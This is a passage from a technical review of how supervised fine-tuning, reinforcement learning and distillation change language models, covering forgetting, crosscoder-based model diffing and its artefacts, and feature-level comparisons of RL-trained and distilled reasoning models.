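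Training on a single batch of the model's own answers gave the sparser update in one study and the worse forgetting in the other. The two studies used different models and settings, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to take a sparse update as a sign that a model has kept its old abilities.

### How much of the drift SFT can avoid

SFT can also stay nearer to its base without any change of text. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty to the usual loss for each weight matrix:

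penalty = λ ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

W₀ is the matrix before training and W is the matrix during it. U and V hold its 768 most important output and input directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes to how the matrix maps its main input directions to its main output directions, but does not penalize other changes. If U and V held all the directions, the penalty would pull every weight back towards its starting value.

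The experiments trained three instruction-tuned models on OpenR1-Math, a public set of maths traces from DeepSeek-R1, so this is distillation from a reasoning model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary SFT raised the average maths score from 36.5% to 37.8% and lowered the average on six other tests from 54.1% to 52.7%. With the penalty, the maths score rose to 39.2% and the average on the other tests fell to 53.4%, about half the drop under ordinary SFT. The activations also stayed closer to those of the base model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary SFT raised the average on the other tests, and the penalty changed the scores very little.

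Another method in the same comparison weights each token by the probability the model already gives it, so unlikely tokens count for less. It lowered Qwen 7B's average on the other tests by only 0.4 points, but the maths average also fell slightly, so the method protects the model partly by preventing it from learning.

The differences are small, and a few tests have only 30 questions. Still, the teacher's traces were the same with and without the penalty. Some of the drift in distilled models is therefore a side effect of ordinary SFT, and a developer could remove it without RL.

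### A rival explanation

*Taming the Implicit* (2026) distinguishes the explanation based on self-generated text from a second one, that variation in the rewards holds back large updates on uncertain examples. The second comes from *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Its June 2026 revision emphasises which questions produce an update. GRPO gets no learning signal from a question when all the answers earn the same reward, so it skips questions that the model has mastered and questions far beyond its ability, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer every time.

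Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images and text, on seven sets of questions in turn. By the end, accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points below each task's best score with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On a hard test of general knowledge, the score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT and rose to 48.3% after GRPO. The size of the gap is uncertain because the SFT runs imitated reference answers at ten times the RL learning rate, and each sequence was run only once.

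Removing the KL penalty left the average on the seven tasks almost unchanged. But training became unstable and needed restarts, and when the model reasoned before answering, its score on a test of whether it reports objects that aren't in an image fell from 86.6% to 74.2%. The penalty may protect some abilities even if it isn't the main reason RL causes less forgetting.

Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. reject the advantage-based explanation because on-policy training on correct answers alone, without comparing answers within a group, also retained old abilities. This is a strong objection to the original version of the explanation but a weaker one to the revised version. If a model always answers a question correctly, the updates from its own answers cancel out on average even without GRPO's formula. If it never answers correctly, neither method has anything to reinforce. Much of the selectivity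 that Lai et al. describe comes from training on the model's own text, and they themselves argue that on-policy data helps by keeping training within the model's competence.

Selectivity alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. SFT on a model's initial answers also leaves out the questions it can't solve, and the model still forgot a lot. Lai and colleagues also tried removing such questions before RL. If those questions have no effect on RL, removing them should have changed little, but average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. The filter removed about half the data, including questions the model might have learned to solve later, so this test isn't decisive either.

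Whichever of these explanations is right, RL does not fully prevent forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained with RL on a series of visual tasks forgot less than those trained with SFT, but still forgot a non-negligible amount. It attributes this to ordinary rewards, which score two correct answers the same even if one moves the model much farther from its earlier state. It proposes an extra reward for answers that cause less drift.

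### What nearness indicates about a goal

The best-supported explanation is that a model stays close to its base when it trains on text it would currently write itself. Low learning rates also help. Reward for correct answers isn't essential. SFT on regularly regenerated answers and SFT on text from an RL run both cause nearly as little forgetting as RL. On-policy distillation also makes small changes to the weights without using that reward.

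This removes one argument that RL did not create a goal. In the example with four answers, suppose the reward went to C and D instead of A and B. The closest model that always earns the reward gives C 60% of the time and D 40%, and its KL divergence from the starting model is again 0.69. The two trained models are equally close to the starting model, but they never give the same answer. Rewarding honest answers and rewarding deceptive ones could likewise produce equally small changes if the starting model was equally likely to give either kind.

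A distilled model's distance from its base partly reflects its teacher's vocabulary, format and response length. SFT would absorb these from any teacher, whether or not the teacher pursued goals, so the distance alone does not show that the model has acquired goals. The experiments with four methods held the selection for correct answers fixed and varied the source of the text. Testing for goals would require the opposite design, in which the model always writes its own text and only the rewarded outcome changes.

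## How a crosscoder compares two models, and how it errs

A similarity score such as CKA measures how much a model's activations have changed, but not which features changed. Model diffing looks for the individual changes, much as a programmer reviews only the lines that differ between two versions of a program. The crosscoder, one of the main tools for this, learns a single dictionary of features from the activations of two or more models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

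### Why researchers use a dictionary

Individual entries of an activation vector rarely have a readable meaning. A model appears to represent far more features than its vectors have entries, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works because only a few features are active on any one token. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from one model's activations. It learns a dictionary of many more directions than the vector has entries and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them.

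A crosscoder learns both models' versions of each feature together, so researchers don't have to match features afterward. If they instead trained a separate autoencoder on each model, they would have to match the two dictionaries. Training is partly random, so those dictionaries might differ even where the models don't.

### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

Both models read the same text. At a chosen layer, each token provides a pair of activations, h(base) from the base model and h(tuned) from the trained one. The encoder turns the pair into a single list of feature activations:

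fⱼ = ReLU( eⱼ(base) · h(base) + eⱼ(tuned) · h(tuned) + bⱼ )

Here fⱼ is the activation of feature j, the two e's are learned vectors, and bⱼ is a learned constant. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive activation. The list of all the f's is the code for that token, and both models share it.

Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation from the shared code:

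ĥ(base) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

ĥ(tuned) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(tuned) + constant

A feature therefore has one activation per token but two decoder vectors, which describe what it adds to each model's activation. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to minimise

loss = ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(tuned) − ĥ(tuned)‖² + λ Σ fⱼ ( ‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(tuned)‖ )

The first two terms measure the reconstruction error. The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps the code sparse by penalizing every active feature, and λ sets its strength. Without the decoder lengths in this term, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every f and lengthening every decoder vector to match, without making the code any sparser.

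Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on some token, and its decoder vectors have length 0.9 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. The feature adds a vector of length 1.8 to the tuned model's reconstruction and one of length 0.2 to the base model's, and its penalty is 2λ.

The penalty adds the two lengths, giving 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. It could instead use the length of the two vectors concatenated, which is √(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.906. Dropping the base model's vector would reduce the sum by 0.1 but the concatenated length by less than 0.006. The sum therefore pushes short decoder vectors towards zero more strongly, which separates shared features from model-specific ones more sharply. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum for this kind of comparison, although the concatenated length gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features.

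### Each model's share of a feature

The simplest way to find model-specific features is to compare the lengths of their decoder vectors. The normalised relative norm (NRN) is the tuned model's share of the total:

NRN = ‖d(tuned)‖ / ( ‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(tuned)‖ )

Lengths of 0.9 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model give a score of 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to the tuned model. Lengths of 0.5 in both models give 0.5, which marks a shared feature. Lengths of 0.9 in both also give 0.5, because the score measures the balance between the models, not the feature's importance.

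Some papers scale the score differently, so thresholds from different papers aren't interchangeable. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the two lengths by the larger length, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. On this scale, lengths of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.94. The paper calls a feature "chat-only" if it scores above 0.9, which corresponds to an NRN of about 0.83.

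In the first use of the method, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The scores formed three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were specific to each model, and most of those had no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared features had decoder vectors that pointed the same way in both models. In a few thousand, however, the two vectors were unrelated or partly opposed, which a score based only on their lengths doesn't detect. This may be because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way.

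The same calculation works for three models. Decoder lengths of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 add up to 1, so they are also the models' shares. An even split would give each model a third. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers a feature dominated by one model if that model's share exceeds 0.5. It also corrects for the width of the models, because the teachers' vectors can have 3,584 entries and the student's only 1,536. The 0.5 rule can miss features that one model mostly lacks. If the shares are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, no model dominates the feature, even though the third model hardly has it. Crosscoders can also cover many checkpoints of a single model, as *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) does to follow features through pretraining.

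### How a shared feature can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can reduce a feature's base-model decoder vector to length zero even when both models have the feature. A zero-length vector is therefore not proof that the base model lacks the feature.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 0.9 to the tuned model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's, and λ is 0.6. If the crosscoder reconstructs a length b of the concept in the base model, the cost there is

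(0.3 − b)² + 0.6b = 0.09 + b²

The loss is lowest at b = 0, so training the crosscoder removes the base model's vector completely. For the tuned model, the same calculation reduces the contribution only from 0.9 to 0.6. The NRN is then 1, although the true share is 0.75, so a concept that tuning tripled in strength looks as if tuning had created it.

Latent decoupling is a different error, in which two model-specific features replace one shared feature. For example, a shared feature with an activation of 2 and a decoder length of 0.5 for each model has a penalty of 2λ. The crosscoder could instead use one feature that exists only in the base model and another that exists only in the tuned model, each with the same activation and decoder length as before. The reconstruction would be the same, and each feature would add λ to the penalty, so the total would still be 2λ and the loss would not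 favor the shared feature.

The training objective can even favour the wrong description. Suppose a concept is active in both models on some texts, only in the base model on others, and only in the tuned model on the rest. An accurate dictionary needs three features, one for each case. But two features, one for each model, reconstruct the activations equally well for the same penalty and leave a dictionary entry free for something else. A researcher would then find a feature that looks new in the tuned model, although the base model already had the concept.

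### Checking for the errors

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes the tuned model's decoder vector for a suspicious feature and finds the multiple of it, β, that best fits a given model's activations on the tokens where the feature is active:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖ β fⱼ dⱼ(tuned) − h(base) ‖²

They compute β for the tuned model in the same way, then divide the base model's β by the tuned model's. In a simple case, β is the concept's strength multiplied by the share of tokens on which it is present, counting only tokens where the feature fires. If the feature fires on 100 tokens and the tuned model contains the concept at full strength on all of them, β(tuned) is 1. If the base model contains it at full strength on 40 of them, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio near 0 indicates that the feature is specific to the tuned model, and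 a ratio near 1 indicates that both models share it.

To distinguish the two errors, they apply the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstructions and its reconstruction errors. After shrinkage, the concept is still in the base model's reconstruction error. In the example above, that error contains 0.3 of the concept, while the tuned model's error, calculated without this feature's contribution, contains 0.9. The ratio is 0.33, above their limit of 0.2. After decoupling, another feature has rebuilt the concept in the base model, so the ratio for the reconstructions is 1, above their limit of 0.5.

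They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. Their L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed the checks. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of ordinary shared features, and error ratios that reached about 0.5. The clear separation of features into three groups was largely an artefact of the loss rather than a property of the models.

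### Replacing the penalty with a fixed number of features

Their remedy is BatchTopK, an existing method that keeps feature activations sparse without penalising their size. If the target is k active features per token, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations, weighted by decoder length, in each training batch of n tokens and sets the rest to zero. After training, a fixed threshold determines which activations to keep.

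Nothing then pushes a short but useful decoder vector to zero, which largely prevents shrinkage. The method also discourages decoupling because it counts active features, and a pair of model-specific copies uses two places in the code where a shared feature uses one.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the same Gemma activations, with about 100 active features per token. In the BatchTopK version, the chat-only features had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared features. The relative norm became a useful guide, correlating at 0.73 and 0.87 with the reconstruction and error ratios. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained with RL.

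They also tested whether the features affected the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chat model's contribution from selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. If the selected features account for the effect of chat training, the output should move closer to the real chat model's. From each crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms and compared the higher half with the lower half. With BatchTopK, the higher half removed 50% of the KL divergence over the first nine tokens they examined, and the lower half removed 6%. With L1, the higher half did no better than the lower half. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead restored most of the difference between the halves, so the L1 crosscoder contained the right features but its norms didn't identify them.

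Both crosscoders missed a lot. Adding the contributions of all their features removed 78% of the divergence over those nine tokens but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part they reconstructed. This is a concern for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer.

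The format of the text also affects what a crosscoder can find. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which describes an earlier L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, left out the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, because they often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues included such markers and found that 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on them. Reasoning models also have markers around their working, so researchers who compare them with a base model have to decide whether to include these markers.

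### The bias towards shared features

Removing the L1 penalty leaves the opposite bias, toward shared features. A crosscoder has limited room in its code and dictionary, and a shared feature reduces both models' reconstruction errors. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature lowers each model's error by 0.6, a total of 1.2, while a model-specific feature lowers one model's error by 1.0. Training favours the shared feature, even though the model-specific feature explains more of its own model.

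Selecting the active features separately for each model removed the preference for shared features. The crosscoder then found more chat-only features, but it also found more decoupled ones, and the number that passed the checks did not rise. Some bias towards sharing therefore seems to protect against false discoveries.

Model-specific features can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to fire on many tokens and mix several meanings. This may be because the crosscoder has few entries for model-specific concepts and has to combine several in each.

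*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the bias by dividing the dictionary before training. Its dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves one set of features for model A, another for model B and a third for both. It encodes and rebuilds A's activations using only A's set and the shared set, and B's using only B's set and the shared set. A feature in A's set has a decoder vector of exactly zero in B, and B's reconstruction error does not affect it, so training cannot turn it into a shared feature.

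They first tested the design on artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. All the crosscoders learned the model-specific concepts later than the shared ones, with a shorter delay for the dedicated version. It recovered more of these concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts assigned to the wrong set. They argue that this is a worthwhile trade-off in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm.

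Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. In the standard crosscoder, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average share of 0.89, not 1. In the dedicated crosscoder, a model-specific feature has a share of 1 by design, so the share is no longer evidence that the feature is really specific. They therefore tested specificity by training a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, using it to translate a feature's direction, and adding the direction to each model's activations as the model generated text. A feature counted as specific if the two models' text changed in different ways. Features from the dedicated sets did better on this test than the standard crosscoder's most extreme features.

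The method found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In a separate comparison, it found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers hadn't known to look for. Most of the features it identified as specific to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers recommend the method only as a first screening. They also caution that a feature specific to one model may represent a concept that the other model represents in a different form.

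These models came from different companies and had different architectures. The method is less promising for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that preliminary experiments of this kind ran into "mirror features", a problem also seen in earlier work. The fixed size of the dedicated sets is one reason to expect trouble. If RL changed only a few features, a crosscoder with thousands of places reserved for each model could fill most of them with copies of shared features, which would be another case of decoupling.

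### Why one code cannot show how each model uses a feature

These scores are all meant to find features that one model has and the other lacks. Training might instead change how often a model uses a feature it already had. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to fire in different places.

The difficulty comes from the shared code. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens in the base model and, after training, on only 650 of them, at the same strength. If the shared code is active on all 1,000 tokens, the best-fitting decoder lengths are 1 for the base model and 0.65 for the tuned one, which gives an NRN of 0.39. If the code is active only on the 650 tokens where both models use the feature, both lengths are 1 and the NRN is 0.5. A feature that still fires on all 1,000 tokens, but at 65% of its old strength, also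 gives 0.39. A change in frequency can therefore look like a change in strength, or not show up in the score at all.

This matters most for RL. Runwal and colleagues found that RL left CKA above 0.999 in every layer they measured, and Nguyen and colleagues found that short RL runs behave almost linearly. If the activations differ that little, most features will have nearly the same decoder vectors in both models and an NRN near 0.5. A researcher relying on NRN could conclude that RL had changed nothing, when it had changed which tokens activate the features.

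### The swap readout

Yu and colleagues developed a way to measure each model's use of the shared features. Their crosscoder has three slots, for the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. Putting the original student's activation in its own slot and leaving the other student's slot empty does not work as a way to find out which features the original student uses.

Suppose the two students have the same activation, with a value of 1 along some feature's direction. If the encoder weights for the two student slots are 0.5 and 0.5, the students' combined input to the feature is 1, and weights of 2 and −1 give the same total. When the students' activations are always the same, nothing in training favors one pair over the other. But if the researcher fills only the first slot, the same activation gives 0.5 with the first pair and 2 with the second, so the result depends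 on which pair training happened to produce.

In the real crosscoders, the two students' activations differed by only 7% to 12% of their length. If W₁ and W₂ are the encoder matrices for the two student slots, and h₁ and h₂ are the activations, then

W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ = (W₁ + W₂) × (h₁ + h₂)/2 + (W₁ − W₂)/2 × (h₁ − h₂)

Training mostly determines the sum of the matrices, which multiplies the large average activation. Their difference multiplies the small gap between the students' activations, so it stays close to its random starting values. In the ordinary joint code, the difference term contributes only 4% to 6% as much as the sum term. If the researcher fills only one slot, the difference term contributes at least as much as the sum term, and the readout becomes unreliable.

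The swap readout puts the same student's activation in both student slots. The gap is then zero, the unreliable term disappears, and the weights in the example give 1 whichever pair training happened to reach. The teacher's activation stays in its own slot. To measure a change, Yu and colleagues do this once with the student before training and once with the student after it, on the same token:

change in the features' input = (W₁ + W₂) × ( h(after) − h(before) )

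The teacher's contribution to a feature's input is the same both times, so it cancels in the comparison. If the input falls from 1.0 to 0.7 and the feature's threshold is 0.8, the feature was active before training and isn't afterwards. Counting how often the feature is active over about 3 million tokens gives its firing rate in each student. In one comparison, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often after on-policy distillation, even though both students had the feature.

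The method also works for checkpoints that the crosscoder never saw in training. In one set of students, the crosscoder reconstructed about 76% of the variance in the activations, whether or not it had been trained on that student. Yu and colleagues then added the measured changes to another student's activations without altering its weights. This raised its average maths score from 18.6% to 21.3%, while the same changes assigned to the wrong features did not help. The test used only 100 problems, but it is some evidence that the readout measures something the model uses.

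The readout can still miss changes. It doesn't cover the roughly one quarter of the variance that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Yu and colleagues also rescale each student's activations to the same average length, which hides any change that makes all of a student's activations longer. Finally, the firing rate doesn't show which tokens a feature fires on. If a feature stops firing on 100 tokens and starts firing on 100 others, its rate stays the same, although the model may now use it for a different purpose. Finding that kind of change requires looking at the individual tokens.

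### Other ways to compare the same models

Crosscoders are one of several options, each with different inputs and different gaps:

| Method | What it takes in | What it gives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | Both models' activations on the same token | One vector of changes | The separate features within that vector |
| Base model's autoencoder, applied to both models | The same activations | Old features that the trained model uses differently | Features absent from the base model |
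| Crosscoder with norm scores | The same activations | Shared and model-specific features | Changes in how often a model uses a shared feature |
| Crosscoder with swap readout | One student's activation in both student slots | Firing rates before and after training | Anything outside the crosscoder's dictionary |
| Transcoder adapter | Both models' weights, activations and outputs | Features of the change in one kind of computation | Changes in attention |
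| Output comparison | Both models' text or token probabilities | Differences in behaviour | The internal cause |

Subtracting one model's activation from the other's is the most direct method. It captures every difference at the chosen layer and token, but mixes them all into one vector. To separate the changes, some researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these difference vectors. This concentrates the dictionary on what changed, although two features that always change together may still be learned as one.

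An autoencoder trained only on the base model can also be applied to the trained model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues note that this shows where the trained model uses the base model's concepts in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference through model-specific features. They expect crosscoders to be the better choice when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation. By that reasoning, the simpler method may suit a short RL run. As a compromise, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* start with an autoencoder for the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the autoencoder and track how its features change.

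Transcoder adapters model the change in computation instead of the activations that result from it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, apply them to the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token's vector separately. At each layer, they keep the base model's MLP and train a small sparse network T to supply what is missing:

MLP(base)(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP(trained)(x)

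The combined model uses the trained model's attention and all its other parts. Training the adapter makes the combined model's outputs and intermediate activations match those of the trained model. Training also mixes layers from the two models and checks that the output stays the same, so that a correction in a later layer can't mask an error in an earlier one. A penalty like the L1 crosscoder's keeps the features sparse.

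Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The base model's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's at 39.2% of positions. A hybrid with the base model's MLPs and the distilled model's other parts differed at 28.5%. Adding adapters reduced this to 13.6% when an average of 0.1 features were active per layer and token, and to 9.2% when 10 were. On most reasoning tests, the adapters recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained through distillation.

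Every adapter feature describes a change in computation, so there is no need to sort shared features from new ones. But even if a feature fires on "wait", the base model may already have had a representation of "wait". The hybrid's result also shows that some of distillation's effect lies outside the MLPs, where the adapter can't capture it. The method would be harder to use on an RL model in one respect, because many of the changes after RL are likely to be weak, and the adapter's penalty can remove weak contributions, as the crosscoder's L1 penalty does.

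Comparing outputs takes fewer resources than any of these methods and works even when a developer doesn't release the weights. But behavioural tests can reveal only what their designers thought to test for, which is Jiralerspong and Bricken's main argument for examining a model's internals. Comparing token probabilities doesn't require deciding in advance which behaviours to test. It can show that a trained model has become less likely to write "wait" at a given point, but not whether that is because the model has stopped detecting errors, learned that checking rarely helps, or picked up a different style.

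## What feature comparisons find in reinforcement-learned and distilled models

Researchers who compare features generally find few or no features unique to the RL model. After SFT on a teacher's traces, however, one group found many new features and another found none. The source of the traces may explain the difference.

### The same problems, learned by reward and by imitation

Shi and colleagues ran the most controlled of these comparisons. They trained an RL model and an SFT model from each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, using one pass over the same 47,000 maths problems each time. They used no KL penalty in the RL runs. The SFT was distillation, since they trained those models on correct traces from Qwen3-32B, a much larger model.

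They then trained crosscoders on the middle layers of each trained model and its base model, using 400 million tokens split equally between DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and general text. Most features had a normalised relative norm (NRN) near 0.5, which means that both models shared them about equally. In the SFT models, a substantial number scored above 0.8, and some scored close to 1, which means they contributed almost nothing to the base model's activations. Others scored near 0, which suggests that SFT had displaced some of the base model's features. Very few features in the RL models scored near 0 or 1. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and RL models together gave similar results, as did a repeat of the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

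The direction of this contrast is more certain than its size. The crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which can make a feature look new when training has only strengthened it. SFT probably changed the strength of more features than RL did, and Shi and colleagues report no check, such as latent scaling, that would show how many of the SFT features are really new. SFT also used a learning rate 50 times that of RL, so part of the contrast may reflect how much training changed each model's weights.

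To see when the features appeared, Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each run, trained a crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model, and listed the 50 features with the highest NRN for each checkpoint. Many features on the first SFT list were still on the later ones. For RL, the lists from neighbouring checkpoints had almost nothing in common until near the end of training. They conclude that SFT settles early on a fixed set of features, while RL keeps changing which features matter most.

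The low overlap for RL could also have a simpler explanation. If hardly any features are specific to the RL model, the 50 highest scores are only slightly higher than many others, and small differences between crosscoders would be enough to reorder the list. The five crosscoders were also separate, and Shi and colleagues warn that feature 2026 in one need not correspond to feature 2026 in another. They describe no step for matching features between checkpoints. The high overlap for SFT suggests that the numbering stayed fairly stable, but the low overlap for RL is still weak evidence of continual reorganisation.

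### Features said to control generalisation

The RL models had trained only on maths, but some also improved on multiple-choice tests of science, medicine and common sense. The 4B model's score on SciQ, a science test, rose from 78.5% to 89.5% with RL and fell to 51.8% with SFT. Shi and colleagues looked for features that might explain why the gains from RL carried over to other subjects.

For each of five tests, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They recorded both models' activations at the last token of each question and scored every feature by how much more active it was in the RL model. They kept only the features that reached at least 20% of the highest score on each test, which left 50 features for the 4B models and 16 for the 7B models.

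They tested these features by intervening in both directions. In the RL model, they set the features to zero. In the base model, they set them to 3.0, a high value. They also tried both interventions on LogiQA, a test of logic, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, neither of which they had used to find the features. The table gives the percentage of the selected questions whose result changed:

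| Test | Answer options | Base model gained, 4B | Base model gained, 7B | RL model lost, 4B | RL model lost, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 36.3 | 12.5 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 36.0 | 24.4 | 43.9 | 24.4 |
| HeadQA | 4 or 5 | 21.2 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 23.8 |
| SciQ | 4 | 38.0 | 55.6 | 14.0 | 44.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | mostly 4 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| LogiQA | 4 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
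| PIQA | 2 | 28.2 | 32.9 | 17.6 | 11.8 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the necessary knowledge and that RL strengthens a small set of features that apply that knowledge in any subject.

The choice of questions makes these numbers look more impressive than they are. The base model had answered every selected question wrongly and the RL model had answered every one correctly, so an intervention could only raise the base model's score or lower the RL model's. Random guessing would get 25% of the four-option questions right, 20% of the five-option ones and 50% of the two-option ones. With the intervention, both base models still scored below those rates on LogiQA and PIQA. If an intervention always moved the model from its original wrong answer to a random other option, the model would get 33% of four-option questions right, which is about what the 4B model achieved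 on three of the tests. The 7B model's results on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are harder to explain this way.

Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a control with random features. If setting 50 random features to 3.0 helped the base model less than setting the chosen ones did, the benefit would depend on which features are set, not just on the disturbance caused by setting them.

Answer format may also explain some of the apparent generalisation. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which is chance for five options, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6%. The smaller model probably had some common sense but failed to answer in the required form. RL raised its score to 50.5%, perhaps mostly by teaching it to pick an option properly. In the 7B model, SFT lowered the CommonsenseQA score to 30.1% but the other four scores by no more than 8 points, which again looks more like a format problem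 than a loss of knowledge. The researchers read the features at the last token before the answer, so features that help a model answer multiple-choice questions would probably pass on all five tests.

The 7B RL model did not generalise to CommonsenseQA, where it scored 76.1%, slightly below the base model. It was still the only model to get some questions right, because two models with similar scores make different mistakes, but those questions provide little evidence about why RL helps in new subjects. Yet a feature had to score highly on them to be among the final 16.

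Shi and colleagues' scoring method could also account for some of the overlap between the tests' feature lists, which exceeded 80% in places. They encoded each model's activation through its own part of the encoder, with the other part empty. This can show a difference between two identical activations, a problem the swap readout avoids. The same false difference would appear on every test, because the encoder's weights don't depend on the test.

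### An RL model with no features of its own

The finding that RL adds few features holds up better. Yu and colleagues, who developed the swap readout, used crosscoders without the L1 penalty. One model they examined was JustRL, which was trained by RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In the weight comparisons, JustRL was the model whose singular values RL had shifted far more than SFT on its own text did, so it was a good candidate for having gained new features. But JustRL dominated none of the crosscoder's 32,768 features.

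The crosscoder also covered two versions of a student, before and after on-policy distillation from JustRL. The comparison could therefore miss a feature that RL created in JustRL and the student then learned, because each model would have about half of the feature and neither would dominate it. This is unlikely, since the trained student's shares of the features had the same distribution as the original student's, and no feature went from absent to active. A weak new feature could still be missing from the crosscoder, which left almost a fifth of the variance in the activations unexplained. JustRL also started from a distilled model, so the result concerns what RL added to a model that already wrote long reasoning.

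Yu and colleagues trained the same student by on-policy distillation from three teachers: JustRL and two 7B models, Skywork-OR1-Math and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In about 3 million tokens of fixed text, every feature that fired at least ten times in one version of the student was also present in the other. For 98.2% to 99.6% of the frequently used features, the firing rate changed by less than 20%.

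Two of these students hadn't learned much. The one taught by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained only 1.9 points on average over three maths competitions, so it is unsurprising that its features stayed the same. The result for JustRL is more informative, because that student's average rose from 41.6% to 56.6%, closing 80% of the gap to its teacher, while only about 270 of some 15,000 frequently used features changed their firing rate by more than 20%.

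Training changed which tokens activated some of the student's features. On a typical token, about 12% of the features active before or after training were active at only one of those times.

The two 7B teachers had features of their own, 42 in Skywork-OR1-Math and 30 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The examples that Yu and colleagues show respond to titles of films and plays, religious texts, place names, dates of web posts and the notation of formulas. None of these looks like a method of reasoning, and the features may exist only because the teachers are larger. The student's share of these features was 0.19 both before and after training, so on-policy distillation did not transfer them to the student.

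### Words that turn the reasoning

Some of the largest changes after training with JustRL were in features for words at which a reasoning trace changes direction. The "Wait" feature fired 35% less often, compared with 34% less in the teacher. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often, compared with 52% more in the teacher. Of two features for "So" and "Therefore", one fired 35% less often and the other 34% more often.

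These features made up six of the 50 that changed most (12%), compared with 0.4% of all features. The other 44 had no such link to these words. There were two such features when Skywork-OR1-Math was the teacher and none when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was.

The training signal may explain why these words stand out. On-policy distillation corrects the student most at tokens where its predictions differ from the teacher's. With JustRL, the difference was at least three times as large at these words as at an average token. After finishing a calculation, for example, a model could continue with "So" and use the result or with "Wait" and check it. The teacher's prediction at that point affects everything that follows.

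The firing rates come from text written by other models and people, so they don't directly measure how often the student writes "Wait". The text contained the same number of "Waits" each time, but after training, the feature no longer appeared in the student's activations at some of them.

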